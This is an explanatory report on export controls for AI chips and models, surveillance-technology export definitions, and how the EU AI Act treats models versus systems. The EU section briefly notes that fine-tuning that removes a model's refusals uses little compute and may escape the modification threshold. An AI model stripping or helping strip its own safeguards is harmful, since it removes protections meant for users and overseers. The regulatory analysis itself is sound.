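The bureau's new rule goes further but still does not classify remote access as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000, which takes at least 758 H100s at 15,832 each.

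A cluster at the threshold is small by current standards. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 have a combined TPP of about 32 million. But DeepSeek reported that the training took only about 2.8 million chip-hours, so a customer with 757 comparable chips could do the same work in roughly five months without crossing the threshold. A training run of 10^26 operations, the old limit in 4E091, would take that customer more than ten years if the chips ran at 40 percent of their listed speed. The threshold therefore seriously hinders the largest training runs but is only a modest obstacle for an efficient developer willing to wait.

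Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together data centres that are networked to share resources and balance their workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading the work over several buildings. A data centre in Malaysia that later rents a thousand H100s to a Chinese company needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips for local customers. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also contains statements about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful, and the firm considers those statements contestable.

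The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The operator must therefore know how many chips its customer uses and what the customer is doing with them.

Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without overturning it. Moving a chip abroad, or changing its use there, is still what triggers the licence requirement. Chips that never leave the United States therefore appear to be outside the rule, even if a Chinese company rents them. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, but an ordinary customer of a hosted model is also unlikely to fall under it, because that customer's requests would have to occupy hundreds of advanced chips.

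### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would address the gap by giving the government authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but the bill has not become law.

Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would target smuggling by requiring a way to check where advanced chips are, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even a reliable location signal would not show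 who was using the chip remotely.

In November 2026 senators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill. On December 3 Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

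### China's proposed controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would control AI models in their own right. It would add 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted, which companies could still export with permission. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The commerce ministry called the revision routine and not aimed at any country, Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported.

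The strictest AI entries depend on where a model's data came from or whom a system serves. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government functions or key information infrastructure. An agent that manages a power grid would fall under this ban, but one that books hotel rooms would not, even if it were built in much the same way. Other entries concern computing clusters, the linked machines on which developers train and run models.

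For large models, the draft distinguishes between transferring technology and providing a service. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but excludes access through websites, apps and application programming interfaces, which let one program call another. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. This suggests a developer might need permission to publish a model containing restricted technology for the first time, whereas 4E091 exempted models once their weights were public.

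The draft was not yet final in early December 2026, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the ministries published the draft.

| Transaction | United States, December 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a closed model's weights abroad | No entry for weights, but catch-all controls may apply | Covered if the model contains restricted technology |
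| Sharing weights that are already public | Generally outside the regulations | Exempt |
| Letting foreign customers call a model hosted at home | Generally no export | Excluded |
| Exporting an AI agent | No entry for agents | Prohibited if it serves defence, core government functions or key infrastructure |

The United States and China both distinguish between handing over a model and answering requests with it, but they restrict different parts of the supply chain. The United States controls chips and has dropped its separate control on the models trained with them. China's draft would control the models and the methods behind them. A Chinese company that installed a restricted model in a Singapore data centre to give local customers faster answers would presumably be deploying it overseas and need permission, but it would not need permission to serve the same customers from Beijing.

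Some of a model's abilities can also leave the country through its answers. A customer can train its own model on a large number of those answers, a technique called distillation, without receiving the original weights. Neither 4E091 nor the Chinese exclusion for interfaces was written to stop distillation.

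## How do surveillance-technology rules separate a surveillance system from its parts?

Governments have defined surveillance products mainly by their functions and by what their makers designed them to do. Ordinary parts usually fall outside these definitions. Governments took this approach because surveillance technology has no equivalent to the figures in export controls on AI chips, which a laboratory can check. A program that breaks into a suspect's phone may use the same techniques as one that a bank runs to find weak points in its own network, and a prison may buy the same cameras as a supermarket.

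The export rules began with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods. Each state then puts the lists into its own law. In December 2013 the group added entries for two kinds of surveillance technology: systems for monitoring internet traffic and tools for breaking into devices.

### Tools for breaking into devices

*Intrusion software* is, roughly, software that is designed or modified to escape detection or defeat a device's protections, and that also extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from an outside source. IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, traced the idea to a British proposal aimed at malware that governments can use to take control of a device.

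The states controlled the systems, equipment and components that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, as well as the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. Suppose a police force buys a spyware product. An officer enters a phone number at a console, which builds a program for that model of phone, sends it in a disguised message and later displays the owner's photographs and chats. The entries cover the console and the tools that build and send the program, but not the program on the phone, which is the intrusion software. As Just Security pointed out, they do not cover the components of the intrusion software either.

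The apparent reason was to protect defensive work. Antivirus companies and researchers constantly exchange malware samples to learn how the malware works, and controlling the samples would have required licences for many of those exchanges. A traveller with an infected phone would also have been carrying a controlled item across the border. But a government that buys spyware needs the console, so controlling the console still affects the sale.

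But the entry for technical knowledge brought much of the defensive work back under the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an American version of them in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, May 2015). The bureau interpreted the controlled knowledge to include proprietary research on computer vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Its proposal also covered some penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. The bureau would normally have refused one for products with rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix.

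Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a phone's photo viewer and writes a program that demonstrates it. Under the proposal, she might have needed a licence to explain the attack to the manufacturer's engineers in Seoul, and users would have remained exposed while she waited for it.

The bureau received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which set out the eventual American rule, commenters objected mainly that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the control on knowledge could cripple security research. The charge of inaccuracy had some merit, because ordinary programs use some of the techniques in the definition. For example, a tool that repairs a running program also changes the instructions that the program follows. Even rights groups that wanted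 controls on exports to repressive governments warned, in joint comments published by the digital-rights organisation EFF (2015), that the proposal would affect important research and testing tools.

The United States did not adopt the proposal. It went back to the other Wassenaar states and negotiated three changes, which they published in December 2017.

| Item | 2013 entries | After the 2017 revision |
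|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software itself | Not covered | Not covered |
| Tools that generate or deliver it | Covered | Covered |
| Tools that operate it or communicate with it | Covered | Covered if they provide "command and control" |
| Knowledge needed to develop it | Covered | Covered, except in exchanges for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Products limited to basic software updates | No specific exclusion | Excluded |

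The Boston researcher can now explain the flaw to the engineers in Seoul without a licence under these entries, because she is disclosing a vulnerability to people who can fix it. The exclusion depends on the purpose of the exchange, so it would not apply if she sold the same explanation to a spyware company abroad.

The American rule took effect in January 2022 with a licence exception that covers most destinations. The exception excludes most sales to government users in a long list of countries and sets tighter conditions for private customers in some of them. Exporters also cannot use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product against a computer system without its owner's permission. A penetration-testing product can therefore qualify when a bank has hired the testers, but not when the exporter knows that the same testers plan to break into a competitor's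 systems. The argument over where to draw the line continued after the revision, and *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), an academic review, found many difficult problems in applying multilateral export controls to offensive security tools.

### Systems for monitoring internet traffic

The other 2013 entry, 5A001.j, covers a system only if it performs all of these functions:

1. It analyses the content of traffic on a large network, such as a country's internet backbone.
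2. It extracts selected content, such as messages and attachments, along with metadata, such as who contacted whom.
3. It indexes what it has extracted.
4. It searches the results by "hard selectors", meaning details tied to a person, such as a name or email address.
5. It maps the relationships of an individual or a group.

Each function has ordinary uses. An internet provider may analyse traffic to block attacks, a search engine indexes pages, and a social network records who knows whom. An entry that covered any one of these functions alone would have covered much of the internet industry. A system that combines all five on a national network can search a population's communications for one dissident and then identify their friends.

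A buyer could try to get around the entry by ordering the traffic analyser from one company and the search software from another. The entry partly prevents this by also covering specially designed components. In its 2015 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that American regulations also prohibit exporting equipment that the exporter intends to be combined with other equipment into a listed system. That would cover a company that knowingly splits an order in two, but not the maker of a general traffic analyser who does not know what the buyer will attach to it.

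The proposed American version of this entry drew far fewer comments than the intrusion entries. That may be because the five conditions left most companies unaffected, or because few companies make such equipment.

The European Union's control list has a related entry for software that police use to analyse intercepted communications. It covers software in the police's own monitoring centre, but not the equipment that a telephone company uses to comply with interception orders and pass the data on. The list separates these two parts of a surveillance operation by who installs and runs them.

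### What the EU counts as a cyber-surveillance item

The EU list follows Wassenaar, so it changes slowly. Regulation 2021/821 added a catch-all control for unlisted *cyber-surveillance items*. Article 2(20) limits these to dual-use products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". The product must be able to do at least one of the following with data from information or telecommunication systems: monitor, extract, collect or analyse it.

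The distinction depends largely on the words "specially designed". The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) interpret them to mean that a product's development and design must have had covert surveillance as their main purpose, though the product may have other uses. Products for purely commercial purposes, such as billing, marketing or network security, are outside this definition even if someone could use them to spy. The American test of the same name starts more broadly, covering any part for use in a listed item, but then excludes many of those parts.

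The guidelines treat surveillance as covert when a person cannot objectively expect it. This can include surveillance in a public place, if someone diverts the data to a purpose that the people concerned do not know about. For example, a shopper who sees a camera above the till probably expects the shop to look for thieves, but may not expect the police to compare her face with photos of demonstrators.

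Cameras themselves are outside the definition because their makers did not design them specially for covert surveillance, and because a camera that films a street does not take data from an information or telecommunication system. But the Council adds that an "entire system" of cameras working with AI or big-data technology could be a cyber-surveillance item.

The guidelines are not entirely consistent here. A later passage excludes "video-surveillance systems and cameras" for filming people in public, without mentioning AI. But the guidelines also give software that processes stored camera images as an example of technology that can analyse data from an information system. The most plausible reading is that filming is outside the definition, but a system may be covered once software analyses the stored footage, provided it also meets the main-purpose test.

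In the police camera-search system, the cameras and servers are outside the definition. So is the foundation model, which its developer also sells for drafting letters. The face-matching module is probably outside too, because it is also used to unlock office doors. The guidelines note that facial recognition has uses such as authentication and is not automatically a cyber-surveillance item. The integrator's finished system is the most likely to qualify, because the integrator designed it to find people in footage. The integrator could still argue that its main purpose was to help police review evidence after a crime.

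### What an exporter has to know

Under Article 5, an item that meets the definition can require a licence only if it is or may be intended for use in connection with internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the national licensing authority tells the exporter that the item is or may be intended for such a use, the exporter needs a licence. If the exporter becomes aware of the intended use through its own checks, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

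According to the guidelines, "aware" means the exporter has positive knowledge of the intended misuse. Knowing that misuse is possible is not enough, but the exporter has a duty to investigate, so it cannot avoid knowledge by asking no questions. "Intended for" requires an assessment of the particular sale, and a theoretical risk does not satisfy the term. The American definition of knowledge seems easier to satisfy because it includes awareness that a use is highly probable.

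The guidelines list warning signs for exporters, including sales material that promotes covert surveillance, reports that a similar product has been misused, and a customer with close links to a government that has a record of repression. Exporters should also ask whether a product could serve as a component of a system that could be used for repression. Another warning sign is a transaction that includes items for setting up or configuring a system with a known history of misuse.

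This gives suppliers of parts some responsibility, but it is unclear how much. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, suggests that the catch-all could cover deep packet inspection technology, which examines the contents of internet traffic. Companies sell it as a civilian security product, and an integrator may later build it into a surveillance system. SIPRI assumes that the component itself meets the "specially designed" test. A supplier whose main purpose was network security could argue that the component does not, even if the supplier had doubts about the customer.

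### Gaps in the European control

According to SIPRI, the EU's control list contains only "single-use" technologies, which their makers designed specifically for police and intelligence agencies. The catch-all could extend control to services that trick mobile networks into revealing a phone's location, and to data-retention systems, which store intercepted material for later searches. Germany and Spain already control data-retention systems under their national lists. The catch-all might also cover facial recognition tools and vulnerability scanners, which can find weaknesses in a company's own network or in someone else's.

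Governments had made little use of the catch-all by October 2024, according to SIPRI, probably in part because exporters did not understand it. Businesses had asked for practical examples and case studies, but the final guidelines contained no case studies. The regulation calls for the European Commission to evaluate the control after September 10, 2024.

SIPRI also doubts that the catch-all covers facial recognition on footage from visible street cameras, because people can see the cameras. CDT Europe, the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, made a more basic objection to the draft guidelines, arguing that surveillance does not have to be covert to violate human rights. If police openly scan faces at a protest, people may stay away because they can see the cameras. A test based on whether the designer intended covert surveillance misses that harm.

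The final guidelines kept the design test. The passage about diverted data addresses part of the objection, because people may notice a camera without expecting facial recognition. The passage does not address cases where the police announce the scanning in advance. That limit comes from the word "covert" in the regulation, so new guidelines alone could not remove it.

CDT Europe also thought the draft's account of awareness left a loophole, because an exporter could accept a government's assurance that its purpose was legitimate and treat the risk as theoretical, even if that government regularly targeted journalists. The final text still says that a theoretical risk is not enough to establish awareness, but it tells exporters to consider the human rights situation in the destination and the customer's connections. An exporter who ignored a well-known record of repression would have difficulty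 showing that its checks were adequate.

Governments have been reluctant to go further for fear of disrupting trade in legitimate security tools. The dispute over the 2013 entries shows that this concern is reasonable. A hospital abroad might need a vulnerability scanner quickly after a cyberattack, and its supplier cannot prove that nobody will use the scanner against another network. In its *Recommendations in Response to EU Commission's Public Consultation Guidelines* (2023), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE supported guidance but warned that it should not prevent exporters from making independent and timely decisions. A catch-all control is less disruptive than a new list entry because it leaves most sales unrestricted, but it requires each exporter to judge its own customers.

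Even a control that covers the right product may not stop a sale. CDT Europe cites a European Parliament inquiry that found the Greek government had admitted licensing exports of the Predator spyware to Madagascar and Sudan. Greece issued two export licences to Predator's seller, Intellexa, in November 2021, after the new regulation had entered into force.

### American limits on buying spyware

The United States also tried to influence the spyware market as a customer. President Biden's Executive Order 14093, from March 2023, bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. In May 2026, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) still described the order as prohibiting such purchases.

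The order defines commercial spyware as an "end-to-end software suite" that lets its user gain remote access to a computer without the consent of the computer's owner, user or administrator. This describes a finished product, so the definition does not seem to include a zero-day exploit sold by itself for somebody else to build into spyware. The order may still reduce the exploit seller's income if its customers lose federal contracts.

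*Spy Games*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the order does not address spyware the government makes itself or mention state or local agencies. Federal agencies may also buy commercial spyware if they determine that it does not pose the risks described in the order.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) tested these limits with a $2 million contract with Paragon Solutions, whose Graphite software can break into phones and read encrypted messages. The government suspended the contract in October 2024 to check whether it complied with the order, according to Access Now, a digital-rights group. Media reported on September 1, 2025, that ICE was lifting the suspension. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at EFF, called Paragon's move to American ownership a way around the order and said that changing owners does nothing to prevent abuse of the software.

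ICE's contract with Paragon closed on January 20, 2026, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, and the Department of Homeland Security later said that ICE no longer had any relationship with the company. Access Now says ICE told members of Congress that it had used Paragon's tools in drug-trafficking cases, but the Michigan Public report called their use an open question.

### The Pall Mall Process

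Export rules and the American order mostly deal with products, but the spyware trade also includes people who find software flaws, brokers who resell them, and investors. Chatham House (2024), a British policy institute, attributes the wide availability of hacking capabilities largely to markets in which companies sell both finished products and their components. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to address this wider market.

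*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) covers the "development, facilitation, purchase, transfer and use" of commercial hacking capabilities. It describes a market of researchers, developers, brokers, resellers, investors, operators and customers, so it covers a supplier of a single exploit even if that supplier never sells a complete product. Governments that support the code intend to consider the risk of repression in export licensing, explore ways to exclude irresponsible vendors from public contracts, and help buyers understand their supply chains. The code also recognises the value of penetration testing and good-faith research.

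The code is voluntary, and each government decides how to apply it. It contains no technical definition that a supplier could use to determine whether its product needs a licence. The code's breadth also worries some researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that its references to controls on researchers could lead to restrictive licensing, as the 2013 Wassenaar entries nearly did in the United States.

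On November 11, 2026, fourteen governments, including the United States, endorsed a second set of guidelines, this time for companies. They apply to businesses that develop, sell or finance hacking capabilities, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). Under the guidelines, companies should vet customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. A credible risk is a lower threshold than the positive knowledge in the EU guidelines, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Most of the 43 countries represented at the conference did not endorse the text.

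Civil society groups had asked for mandatory technical "kill switches" and stronger checks on customers (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre called on governments to make the standards law and extend scrutiny across the supply chain. Binding standards would need to distinguish brokers who supply spyware companies from researchers who report flaws to manufacturers. The Wassenaar states made that distinction in 2017 based on the purpose of an exchange.

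### City approval for surveillance technology

Some American cities require their elected council to approve surveillance technology before the police or another department acquires it. San Francisco adopted such an ordinance in 2019. Its definition includes software, devices and systems that a department uses to collect, keep, process or share information that could be linked to a person or group, as well as products designed or primarily intended for that purpose. The information can be visual, audio, location or biometric data, among other kinds.

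The word "used" makes San Francisco's definition much broader than the EU's. A street camera can count as surveillance technology there because the police use it to record people, whatever its maker intended. The police could not avoid the ordinance by buying cameras from one company and search software from another, because either purchase could need approval.

Such a broad definition would also include a clerk's laptop, so the ordinance has a long list of exemptions. Among them are:

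- office equipment in common use, such as computers, telephones and printers
- databases of ordinary city business, such as permits and licences
- cybersecurity systems that protect city data
- door-entry and employee identification systems
- hand-held cameras that staff operate manually and that are not designed for secret use
- equipment that cannot record, transmit or give remote access, such as night-vision binoculars

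The exemptions depend mostly on a product's function and ordinary use. An office door-entry system is exempt, for example, while a police camera-search system would need approval. Departments also need approval to use technology they already own in ways their existing policy does not allow. The police could therefore need permission to use a new search function that a supplier added to the city's cameras through a software update, even though they had bought nothing.

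The same ordinance banned city departments from obtaining or using facial recognition. Officials then realised that many employees had iPhones, which the ordinance in effect banned because of one component, the feature that can unlock the phone by recognising its owner's face. Later in 2019 the supervisors changed the ordinance to let departments keep such devices if they needed the other functions and had no reasonable alternative, but kept the ban on using the facial recognition.

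In March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened the approval process for the police, letting officers start using a new surveillance technology before the supervisors had approved a policy for it and giving the department a year to submit one.

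## When does the EU AI Act regulate a model, and when a system?

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. The system rules depend mostly on what a system is for. The model rules apply to any developer that supplies a sufficiently general model in the EU, whatever its customers do with it. A company that builds a chatbot on its own model has to follow both.

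Under the Act, a *provider* develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. In the police camera-search system, the foundation model's developer is the provider of the model, the integrator is the provider of the system, and the police force is the deployer.

### How models entered the law

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 covered only systems. It followed European product-safety law, in which a manufacturer states what a product is for and shows that it is safe for that purpose. An AI system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system intended for ranking job candidates would have faced strict duties, and one intended for recommending films almost none. This approach suited software built for one task, but not language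 models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. The proposal did not mention general-purpose AI.

The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, tried to settle the uncertainty in a November 2021 draft. Under this draft, supplying a general-purpose system would not in itself bring a developer under the Act. A company that gave the system a regulated purpose would become its provider. Developers would no longer be responsible for uses they had not chosen, but a small recruitment firm could be responsible for a model it had not trained and could not inspect.

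In December 2022 the Council adopted a position that moved much of the burden back to developers. If a general-purpose system might be used for a high-risk purpose, its developer would have to meet the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later. A developer could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, in good faith. Almost any capable language model can rank job applications, which is a high-risk use, so most developers would have had to either meet requirements designed for finished products or disclaim all high-risk uses.

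OpenAI released ChatGPT less than a week before the Council adopted its position. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for its own version, which included separate duties for foundation models. These applied regardless of use, so nobody would have needed to guess a model's purpose. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, document each model and register it in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to summarise the copyrighted material they used for training. Small developers would have had much the same duties as OpenAI.

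France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for models in November 2023, during the final negotiations. They wanted binding rules only for applications and codes of conduct for models, partly out of concern for European developers. In December the negotiators agreed on modest documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models, with safety duties only for the most capable ones. The Act became law in 2024 with these separate rules for models.

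### When a model becomes a system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the Act's text, shows that the July 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged. The Act does not separately define "AI model".

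According to Recital 97, a model is an essential component of an AI system, but it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system itself. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law, but recitals create no duties.

| Product | Who has the model duties | Who has the system duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model for download | The developer | Nobody, until someone builds a system with it |
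| General-purpose model behind an interface for developers | The developer | The customer that builds a product on it |
| Chatbot from the model's own developer | The developer | The developer |
| Agent built on another company's model | The model's developer | The company that builds the agent |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support most of these results. A developer that uploads a model to a public repository has placed it on the market, and remains its provider even though another company hosts the files. A developer also places a model on the market by offering access through an application programming interface (API), or by first releasing the model inside a chatbot or phone app. Including chatbots and apps prevents developers from avoiding the model duties by never selling the model separately.

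The API case is less clear than the table suggests. A hosted model usually comes with filters and other software, and recital 97 does not specify how many added components turn a model into a system. The distinction matters because some duties apply only to providers of systems. Since August 2026, for example, providers of systems that generate images have had to put machine-readable marks in the images, with a grace period until December for systems already on the market. A developer that sells only API access could argue that its customers are responsible for the marks.

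The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent that pays a company's invoices overnight and has no user interface is still a system, because the company that built it has connected a model to other components, such as an email account and a bank account. Recital 97 mentions a user interface only as an example of such a component. If the company built the agent for its own use, the company is both provider and deployer, since the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for itself.

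In the camera-search system, the makers of the servers and the ordinary cameras have no duties under either set of rules. The face-matching module performs only one task, so the rules for general-purpose models do not apply to it. If its maker supplies only the trained model, the module is presumably not a system either. If the maker adds a program that accepts a photograph and returns a name, the module probably meets the definition of a system, and its intended purpose helps determine whether it is high-risk.

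### Two compute thresholds

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines give an indicator. A model is likely to be general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion weights on a large amount of data, about 17 trillion tokens by the formula used earlier for Llama.

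The indicator can be wrong in either direction, and the European Commission's guidelines give examples. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the indicator, because it generates text, but is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else. A chess or weather model trained with the same amount of compute does not meet the indicator. A model trained with too little compute to meet the indicator can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

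The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model trained with more compute than this is among the most capable and therefore poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Llama 3.1, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, and can classify a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

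A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it, which can be before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is not among the most capable, but it has the burden of proof. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the category, because providers of models in the category must have safeguards anyway.

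Whether a model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold also depends on which computing the developer must count. A developer that generates 100 private training examples with a model and keeps the best ten must count the computing used for all 100. It need not count safety tests, failed experiments, or the training of a larger "parent" model from which it distilled the new one. A distilled model can therefore have many of its parent's abilities and stay below the threshold. The safety duties then apply only if the Commission designates it or it otherwise proves to be among the most capable models.

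### Companies that modify a model

Many companies fine-tune models they did not build, and the Act does not specify when this makes them providers of a new model. The European Commission considers them providers if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

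Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model with 400 billion weights on 12.5 trillion tokens. A legal publisher that fine-tunes the whole model on five billion tokens of court judgments uses about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.04 percent of the original compute. The publisher does not become a provider of the model, because it would have to use more than a third of the original compute, or 10^25 FLOP, which means training on more than about 4.2 trillion tokens. It may still be the provider of a system if it sells a legal research tool based on the model.

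Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the publisher does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant threshold instead. The original model in this example poses systemic risk, so the replacement figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore make the publisher a provider only if it neither knew nor could estimate the original figure. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the replacement figure is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

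A company that exceeds the one-third threshold when modifying a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model poses systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the company takes on the safety duties. The Commission expects few companies to exceed the threshold at present. The threshold is a poor guide to some changes that take very little computing, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly altered the model's systemic risk, since the threshold is only indicative.

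### Models that a developer keeps out of the EU

Suppose a Californian developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into a recruitment tool and sells the tool in Ireland. The developer has never offered the model in the EU. According to the guidelines, the model still enters the EU market as part of the tool, and the developer is the model's provider.

The developer can prevent this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover systems that others intend to sell there. If the Canadian company sells the tool in Ireland anyway, it becomes the provider of both the tool and the model. It would then have to publish a summary of training data that it may never have seen, and the sale would probably breach its contract with the developer. An integrator in this position has good reason to choose a different model.

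Meta's licence for the image-reading models in Llama 3.2 withheld rights from companies based in the EU but let people there use products containing the models. Such a partial exclusion still allows use in the EU, so a developer relying on it would presumably remain the provider.

### What providers of models must do

The European Commission lists these duties for all providers of general-purpose models:

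- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give integrators the information they need to use the model and meet their own duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and misuse.

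Providers of open-source models need only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the model poses systemic risk. This exemption requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Even if anyone can download the weights, a model does not qualify if its licence requires a separate agreement from companies with very large numbers of users, as Meta's Llama licences do. A provider also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and shows users paid advertisements.

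These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

### Who supervises the model and the system

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has always been solely responsible for enforcing the model rules. Under the original Act, national authorities supervised most systems. If one company had built both the model and the system, the AI Office could monitor the system too, but the Act did not clearly exclude national authorities from supervising it.

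Regulation 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, made the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems. It also extended this power to systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group, and to AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives the legislators' aims as coherence, clarity and effectiveness.

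For systems built by the same provider or group as the model, there are four exceptions:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws that the Act lists, such as medical devices
- systems in the high-risk category for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply
- systems provided by police or border authorities, or by financial institutions for their financial services
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice

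Systems used by EU institutions are also outside the AI Office's power, because the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees them.

Two nearly identical products can have different supervisors. If a model developer sells its own recruitment tool, the AI Office supervises both the model and the tool. If an independent company sells a competing tool based on the same model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises only the model. A national authority supervises employers that use either tool, unless they belong to the model developer's corporate group.

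The exception for the police depends on who provides the system. If the foundation model's developer built the camera-search system and sold it to a police force, the AI Office would apparently supervise the developer, while a national authority would supervise how the force uses it. If an independent integrator built the system, as in the running example, the national authority would supervise the integrator too.

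Because of this division, a national authority investigating a high-risk system may be unable to obtain information about the model inside it. The authority can then ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. A national authority can also ask the AI Office to look into a system that only the AI Office supervises, but may have to wait up to four months to learn whether the Office will act.

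### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over models on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models, require changes, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Among the rules for systems, the bans on certain practices and the new transparency rules are now enforceable, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but the main duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027.

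The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

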